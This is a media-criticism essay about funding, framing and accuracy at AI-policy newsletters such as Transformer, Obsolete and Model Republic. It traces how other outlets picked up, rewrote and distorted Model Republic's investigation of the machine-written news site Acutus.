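All three critical articles are mainly about Tarbell's fellowships and grants, and none examines Transformer, Obsolete or Model Republic in detail. Some of their points apply less to the newsletters. NBC's readers don't expect an outside group to be paying the reporter, whereas Transformer's about page lists its main funder and its views on AI. Dossier's price per article doesn't apply to salaried writers.

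The point about selection applies more strongly to the newsletters than to fellows at outlets like Bloomberg. Tarbell doesn't pay a Bloomberg fellow's editors, who can reject a story or ask for a different one. Transformer has no such host, and while Tarbell was its publisher, Tarbell employed both the reporters and their editors with money from the same donors. The choice is even simpler for a donor to Obsolete, because Lovely writes all of it and his opinions were public before he started the newsletter. Hidden influence is hardly a concern with Model Republic, since The Midas Project openly wants to change how AI companies behave.

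Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument about AI safety research groups in a post that Transformer quoted in October 2025. He wrote that their staff included many of his friends but lacked "a broad range of intellectual diversity", which he thought tainted their technical work. A six-person newsroom could have the same problem. Hashim has partly compensated by opening Transformer to outside writers who disagree with him, though he still decides whom to invite.

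Companies also have their own reasons for bringing up these ties. When Nvidia fought a bill in 2025 that would have given American buyers priority for its chips, it called the bill's supporters "AI doomers" with links to effective altruism, as Transformer reported. Many of those supporters were traditional critics of China. Even when such a link is real, it doesn't show that a person's argument is wrong.

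OpenAI also funds journalism. Richard Tofel, former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls the company the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) counted $25 million in cash to newsrooms over the past few years, about as much as Tarbell's entire recorded income. He disclosed that two of the organisations that have distributed OpenAI's money, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, are occasional clients of his.

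Tofel has often seen editors resist their funders, but he thinks the temptation to avoid offending a funder grows with the size of the gift. He also argues that a disclosure should name the original source of the money, not just the intermediary. By that test, Obsolete's short note is a better disclosure than the line at the bottom of a Tarbell-supported article.

He worries less about the coming wave of donations from people who got rich from AI, because there will be many donors with different motives. This reasoning doesn't apply to Transformer while it depends mainly on one donor.

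### Accuracy, story choice and framing

People arguing about these ties often conflate three questions: whether a story's facts are true, whether the choice of stories is slanted, and whether the framing is advocacy. A publication can do well on one and badly on another.

Knowing a reporter's ties is least useful for judging facts that readers can check. A reporter's funding doesn't change the wording of a bill, a tax return or a letter on a company's own website. Ties matter more when readers have to trust the reporter's judgement, for example about whether an anonymous source was well placed or whether a missing reply was important. In the NBC case, OpenAI could have disputed the facts but, according to Tani, complained about the funding instead.

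Transformer's choice of stories is harder to defend. It has investigated the money or support behind American Edge, American Resolve, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, all broadly on the industry's side. It criticized Public First Action, which is on the other side, in a passage of its article on Build American AI. This is not a complete list, and industry groups started spending earlier. But Public First Action had also taken millions from donors it did not name, the kind of secrecy Transformer investigates elsewhere.

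Transformer reports on the AI safety community. Its archive includes criticism of Anthropic, and in August 2026 it published a feature by Celia Ford on a training camp for social media influencers who warn about AI. The issue that promoted the feature, *A secret AI framework won't work*, described it as a look at whether TikTokers could make existential risk mainstream, which is a question about whether the campaign would succeed. By contrast, Transformer's headline on Build American AI's recruitment of supporters was about how to "buy" a movement.

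A harder test would be for Transformer to investigate Coefficient Giving itself. In 2023, as Tani recalled, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", funded fellows working on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. Transformer's own rules would allow it to publish a story like that with a disclosure, but that doesn't establish whether it would look for one.

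The clearest case of advocacy in Transformer's framing is the essay that opened *A deal not worth making* in October 2025. Some members of Congress and the AI industry wanted preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and the policy writer Anton Leicht had urged AI safety advocates to accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI. They thought the advocates' bargaining position would weaken as child safety and jobs came to dominate the debate and the industry's super PACs started spending.

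Hashim called this "a terrible idea" and gave three reasons. He thought the super PACs were less dangerous than they looked, because there was little evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC they were modelled on, had swung elections. Broad preemption had failed to get 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time. And if safety advocates abandoned their allies on child safety and labour, they would have no one to help them in later fights.

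He recommended a narrower bargain in which Congress would require transparency from frontier AI companies, give the federal government's AI testing centre a firm legal basis and perhaps set up mandatory tests, and would override state laws only on those subjects. He concluded, "Safetyists should show some backbone and keep fighting."

The predictions about elections and Senate votes are ordinary political analysis that someone with no stake in the outcome could have written. But the advice about backbone and allies is a journalist telling one side how to win. Hashim signed the essay, summarised his opponents' argument fairly and agreed with them that a law was worth pursuing soon. He referred to safety advocates as "they" rather than "we".

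But the essay doesn't remind readers that his main donor also funds groups on the side he was advising. That reminder would have been more useful than the disclosure about the article on measuring pain.

Hashim has remained just as open about his opinions. In September 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) led with an essay in which he called the president's position "terrible policy", as he had in The Guardian that week. Readers are unlikely to mistake the essay for neutral reporting.

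Small word choices are easier to miss. Hashim and Irwin wrote in their October 2026 essay on super PACs that the industry's donors had hoped to use "obscene amounts of money" to buy AI policy, while money on the other side would "spring into action". They did call Public First "Anthropic-backed" and linked to filings for both sides, so readers could use the numbers even if they rejected the wording. The essay quoted no response from Leading the Future, although Transformer promises to seek one before criticising an organisation.

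### Checks for a single article

A reader can do most of the following in a few minutes, without settling whether the publication as a whole is biased:

1. Look for a disclosure in the article itself, then compare it with the publication's funding page.
2. Find out who supplied the story, and whether that person or their employer has a dispute with its subject.
3. Separate what a public record establishes from what the writer infers, and see whether the headline keeps that distinction.
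4. See whether the subject had a chance to reply.
5. Imagine the same evidence with the sides reversed, and decide whether it would still be convincing.

Model Republic's article about the news site Acutus is a good test case because it combines strong evidence with strong interests. Johnston put his name on the article, but it doesn't disclose funding or mention The Midas Project, the advocacy group that publishes Model Republic.

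Johnston identified his source, Calvin, by name and job. Johnston mentioned the Twitter account targeting him, but not that OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and The Midas Project the year before. The subpoenas were better documented than the account and more relevant to an article accusing OpenAI's allies, and they gave both Johnston and Calvin a grievance against the company.

Johnston mostly separated evidence from inference in the text, and he introduced the claim about the super PAC with "If I'm right". But he put that passage under a heading about "OpenAI's growing astroturf campaign", which presents the connection as fact. He also reported no reply from anyone he accused.

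Suppose the sides were reversed, and a newsletter funded by Leading the Future found a site full of machine-written articles in favour of AI regulation. The newsletter linked the site to Coefficient Giving through a public relations firm's client list and some shared talking points, and asked nobody for comment. A fair reader would accept that software wrote the articles, but would want to see a payment record before believing the link to Coefficient Giving.

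Johnston also criticised Acutus for quoting the firm's president without disclosing the firm's apparent role in the site, calling the omission "a striking departure from basic journalistic norms". By the same norms, Johnston should have told his own readers about the subpoenas.

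## How larger news outlets pick up the stories

Many people learn of a newsletter's finding from another outlet. Journalists there may have checked the finding or only rewritten it, and the headline seldom makes clear which. The term "pick-up" covers both, and several other ways of using a newsletter's work.

The simplest kind of pickup is a link from a site that collects other people's articles. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers opposing a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, listed the article on its website with Johnston's name, the newsletter's name and the date. The listing kept the headline's question about whether the pundits were getting paid, and Johnston's cautious statement that the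 similarities "hint at" coordination. Listing an article doesn't involve checking it, though a listing by a well-known institution can look like an endorsement.

In January 2025 Hashim appeared on AXRP, a podcast about research into AI's existential risks, in the episode *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (2025). The host asked why AI didn't have more specialist news, given that even pig farmers have a newsletter. Hashim said there was more than he would have expected a couple of years earlier, mostly in technology publications, and that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal now had reporters covering AI. The podcast's listeners already followed AI risk, so the appearance probably did little to bring Transformer to a wider public.

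In September 2026, Lovely told readers of Obsolete that John Nichols, executive editor of The Nation, would interview him live about his book. The book was not yet out and The Nation had published his reporting before, so the event was more like promotion than an outside newsroom picking up one of his findings.

### How the Acutus story spread

Johnston's investigation of the machine-written news site Acutus, published in Model Republic on 24 April 2026, had the most traceable pick-up of any story from these newsletters. Acutus's operators had tried to get the site's own articles picked up by releasing them under a licence that let anyone republish them, offering them as a free wire service and giving AI companies' web crawlers generous access. This hadn't worked, at least on X, where Johnston found only four posts linking to the site.

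His exposé did much better. The freelance writer Luke James soon summarised it for Tom's Hardware in *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. James credited Johnston and Model Republic, and added background on the super PAC Leading the Future, including its launch date and stated aims. He reported no new evidence about Acutus and did not mention contacting anyone.

The technology site Futurism published a second credited article, Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Landymore asked OpenAI about the apparent links, which Johnston had not reported doing, but got no answer before publication. He also asked readers to send in anything they knew about Acutus. His reporting produced no new facts.

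Mashable's writer credited Johnston and seems to have visited the sites involved. The article quoted a passage about Acutus's methods that Johnston had not used, and mentioned a "quick glance" at the client list of Novus, the public relations firm he had connected to the site. It also disclosed that Mashable's parent company was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Johnston had not told his readers that OpenAI had subpoenaed his own organisation.

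On 26 April the technology blog Creative Collaboration reposted the Mashable article without a byline, as *An OpenAI-linked news outlet appears to be entirely AI-generated* (2026). The clearest sign of its origin is the disclosure at the bottom, which mentions Mashable's parent company. Someone who found both copies could easily mistake them for separate reports.

The Verge also ran a short item. AIChief, a site that publishes AI news, then rewrote it as *Is OpenAI's PAC funding an AI-staffed 'news' site?*, with a label saying that The Verge had "originally reported" the story. The Verge had itself picked the story up, and the rewrite mentions neither Johnston nor Model Republic. This is the clearest case in this chain of a publisher using the finding without crediting the person who made it.

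Advocacy groups were among the quickest to use the story, because some of them were in it. PauseAI added an email it had received in February from "Michael Chen", the apparently nonexistent reporter, asking about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Mashable's writer found an article on Acutus with almost the same phrase in its title. This supports Johnston's claim that whoever ran the site sent the emails, not a prankster using its name.

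Two more accounts appeared in August, more than three months after the original. On 3 August, the website Plagiarism Today credited Johnston and described Acutus as online but inactive. A day later, the business software company Enterprise DNA reported in a brief, *A super PAC backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and a16z is tied*, that the site had been taken offline. It referred to "the original report" without naming its author.

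### What changed in the retelling

Johnston had strong evidence that the reporters were AI bots, and he stated this as fact in his headline. He had much less evidence that OpenAI's super PAC was funding the site, and wrote only that it "appears to be funding" it. Mashable's headline, as the blog reposted it, qualified the wrong claim. It used "appears" for the claim that AI had generated the articles, but called the outlet "OpenAI-linked" without qualification. The text of Mashable's article was more careful, making its conclusion conditional on Johnston's reporting and inferences being correct.

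The headlines in Tom's Hardware and Futurism also used "linked". The word is hard to prove wrong, since a shared client is a kind of link, but many readers will take it to mean that somebody has established a relationship. Landymore's headline left out the super PAC and linked the bots to OpenAI itself. Johnston had encouraged this by beginning one paragraph with the suggestion that the super PAC "may be using" Acutus and ending it by writing that OpenAI appeared to be funding the site. In the article, Landymore was more cautious than Johnston, calling the evidence circumstantial and allowing that the connection might "prove to be unsubstantiated".

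Accounts further removed from the original were even less cautious. PulseAugur's *OpenAI-linked news site uses bots to interview people under fake journalist bylines*, a machine-written summary of the Tom's Hardware article, changed "linked to" to "affiliated with" and called the super PAC "OpenAI-backed". James had written that OpenAI's president backed it, and the company insists on that distinction. PauseAI told its readers that the investigation pointed to OpenAI as the "likely backer". By September, Lovely was writing in Obsolete that Johnston had caught the super PAC's sister organisation paying for the work, but Johnston had found no payment.

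Some articles are inconsistent. Plagiarism Today acknowledged that OpenAI and Leading the Future might be telling the truth when they distanced themselves from Acutus, but also described Acutus as a site "backed by massive companies, Super PACs and PR firms". It reported that almost all 94 Acutus articles supported causes or companies that Novus represented, but Johnston estimated that more than a third of them read like paid advocacy for an interest group.

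The retellings also contained plain mistakes. Landymore wrote that a human did one of the five steps in the site's editorial review, but Johnston had written that AI apparently did all five. James wrote that the bots sought quotations "under fake bylines", but Johnston had reported that Acutus had no bylines; the name "Michael Chen" appeared in an email.

The mistake about bylines helps trace how the story spread. PulseAugur repeated it in a headline and made it worse by saying the articles themselves had fake bylines. Two articles with the same unusual error very probably share a source, even if neither names it. Correct details are weaker evidence of a shared source, because reporters working separately would both get them right.

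A strong finding can also look weak when its original source isn't credited. Enterprise DNA called the sourcing thin and advised readers to skip the story until "primary reporting" confirmed it. That reporting had been public since April, with screenshots and the address of the site's database. Enterprise DNA's brief also misreported the central incident, saying that one of the site's articles, rather than an email, had posed as a human reporter.

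Developments Today's *An AI-era media controversy is taking shape around a little-known news outlet* was also a third-hand summary, but it credited its sources better. It named Mashable, where its writer had found the story, and Model Republic, which had published the original, so readers could go straight to Johnston's evidence.

### When repetition counts as confirmation

A search for Acutus in August could have found a dozen pages, nearly all based on Johnston's article. It is therefore better to judge the story by looking for independent evidence for each claim than by counting pages.

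| Claim | Evidence from someone else |
|---|---|
| "Michael Chen" wrote to critics of the AI industry | Emails received by Encode and PauseAI |
| AI wrote most of the articles | None in the follow-ups, though anyone could inspect the code |
| Novus listed Targeted Victory as a client | Mashable's writer apparently looked at the list |
| A founder of Targeted Victory ran Leading the Future | Earlier reporting by Transformer |
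| A vendor working for Leading the Future used Acutus | The super PAC's own statement |
| Leading the Future or OpenAI paid for Acutus | None |

The follow-ups added very little to this table. The most important addition, about the vendor, came from Leading the Future's response to the article. None of the outlets that picked up the story identified the vendor.

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* had documented the fourth claim separately. It described Zac Moffatt as a co-founder of Targeted Victory who had recently taken a senior post at Stagwell, the firm's parent company. Johnston, James and Landymore all called him Targeted Victory's chief executive. He may have held both jobs, but their agreement isn't enough to confirm it, because two of their articles relied on the third.

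Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 35% likely to be true. If an outlet would rewrite the story whether or not the claim was true, the rewrite shouldn't change that estimate, and neither should ten such rewrites. But suppose a reporter investigates independently, and would confirm the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A confirmation from that reporter raises the probability to about 81%. In practice, a rewrite is slight evidence for the claim, because an editor might have turned down a story that looked wrong.

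A week after Johnston's article, Taylor Lorenz, who covers influencers and politics, reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video promoting the message of Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit. According to Lovely's account in Obsolete, the campaign had offered Lorenz money too. She had first-hand evidence and didn't need Johnston's, although the timing makes her article look like a follow-up. Her reporting makes it more believable that the super PAC's network used hidden promotion, but it doesn't establish who paid for Acutus.

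Lorenz and Johnston later worked together and connected Build American AI to two X accounts that posed as opposite sides of the AI debate. One mocked people who worry about the technology, while the other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them and posted violent imagery. For a small newsletter, such a collaboration may be more valuable than a dozen rewrites because it adds a second reporter with her own sources.

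A larger outlet may also find it easier to get an answer. OpenAI denied to WIRED that it had provided Build American AI or the super PAC with "funding or any other support", and a spokesman commented to The New York Times the same month. Lovely got no reply in September, but he had given the company less than a day. Size doesn't fully explain who gets a response, since OpenAI responded to Irwin at Transformer but not to Futurism.

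### Citations of Transformer and Obsolete

When Transformer announced in October 2026 that it was leaving Tarbell, it said it had "regular citations" from The New York Times, The New Yorker, The Washington Post and many others. The claim may well be accurate, but the announcement linked to no examples and also asked foundations for money.

This is hard to check by searching a newspaper's archive for "Transformer" alone, because the word is also the name of the type of neural network behind most chatbots and will bring up thousands of irrelevant articles. Searching for the names Hashim, Irwin and Ford works better. Describing the pickup as "regular" would also require several dated examples from each newspaper.

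The content of a newspaper's citations matters more than their number. If a reporter at The Washington Post credited Transformer with finding a payment in a tax return, the reporter would be relying on Transformer's accuracy, and might have looked at the return as well. If the reporter quoted Hashim's opinion of a bill, that would show only that he is articulate and available for comment. A newspaper can quote an editor because he is known to favour regulation, to balance someone from the industry.

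Lovely's September post is a clear example of the first kind, though it appeared in another newsletter. He credited Irwin with obtaining Nathan Leamer's text messages naming OpenAI as a funder, but gave the wrong month for them.

Some pick-up also comes from marketing. In its April 2026 advertisement for a head of audience, Transformer listed possible duties that included getting its reporters on radio, television, podcasts and panels, and forming partnerships with other outlets. Most publications do this, and it isn't improper. But an appearance that a publicist arranged is weaker evidence of a reporter's standing than a rival newsroom's decision to credit a scoop.

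Obsolete's exclusives are harder to trace through the press. OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general is now online in full, so a journalist can quote it without having heard of Lovely. The easiest reactions to trace to his exclusive on Anthropic's safety commitments came from the company, which sent him two replies, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. These reactions led to additions to the article, which made them more useful to readers than a newspaper's rewrite would have been.

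Similar wording or timing doesn't establish that a larger outlet borrowed from Lovely. Fortune's headline about the Anthropic copyright suit used the phrase "business-ending" three days after Lovely's did, but the phrase came from a law professor whom both reporters could have found. Stories can also appear at about the same time because sources often contact several reporters at once, as the organisers of the AI workers' letter on SB 1047 probably did.

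### Writing for larger outlets

Lovely and Hashim can also reach a larger audience by writing for bigger publications themselves, where an outside editor can question the argument or reject the article. Lovely has published in The Nation, Bloomberg, TIME and MIT Technology Review, among others, and sometimes tells Obsolete subscribers about these articles.

Outside editors don't catch every error. Some of Lovely's mistakes about SB 1047, for example, appeared in The Nation. An editor is more likely to notice a headline that goes beyond the evidence, such as Obsolete's about what OpenAI had "admitted", than a mistake they could find only by comparing several versions of a bill.

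On 16 September 2026, The Guardian published an article by Hashim criticising President Trump's position on AI. Two days later, Hashim and colleagues argued in Transformer that the position was also bad politics, and referred readers to the Guardian article for the argument that it was bad policy. They relied on opinion polls, including one in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In this case, the larger outlet published first and the newsletter developed the argument. Because Hashim contributed to both pieces, they are not independent sources of the criticism.

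These newsrooms also aren't completely separate from the newsletters' backers. The Guardian, Bloomberg and TIME have all hosted fellows paid by Tarbell, which was still Transformer's publisher when Hashim's article appeared. But their editors have their own reputations to protect and don't depend on Tarbell for most of their income, so their decision to publish a story is some evidence of its merit.

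### What the newsletters take from larger outlets

Newsletters use far more reporting from large newsrooms than large newsrooms use from them. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026), published on 28 August 2026, is typical. Its main essay began with the public's dislike of data centres, then turned to AI's coming effect on jobs and to news about what Anthropic planned to tell investors before its stock market listing. The essay introduced that news, a Reuters story, with "It was reported this week" and a link, so subscribers who didn't click would not have learned that it came from Reuters.

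The same thing happens to newsletters when a site like AIChief rewrites their work, although a link to the original is much better than no mention of it. Repeating another outlet's reporting can also mislead the next reporter. Someone who quotes a fact from Transformer's weekly issue and credits Transformer may be relying on Reuters. A reader who then treats the two as separate sources will mistake a single report for two that confirm each other.

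Lovely's September post about OpenAI and its president's super PAC drew on and credited WIRED, The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The New Yorker, Transformer and Johnston. The Wall Street Journal, for example, had reported that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. The post contained no new documents, but it brought together facts that readers of any single newspaper would have seen only in part.
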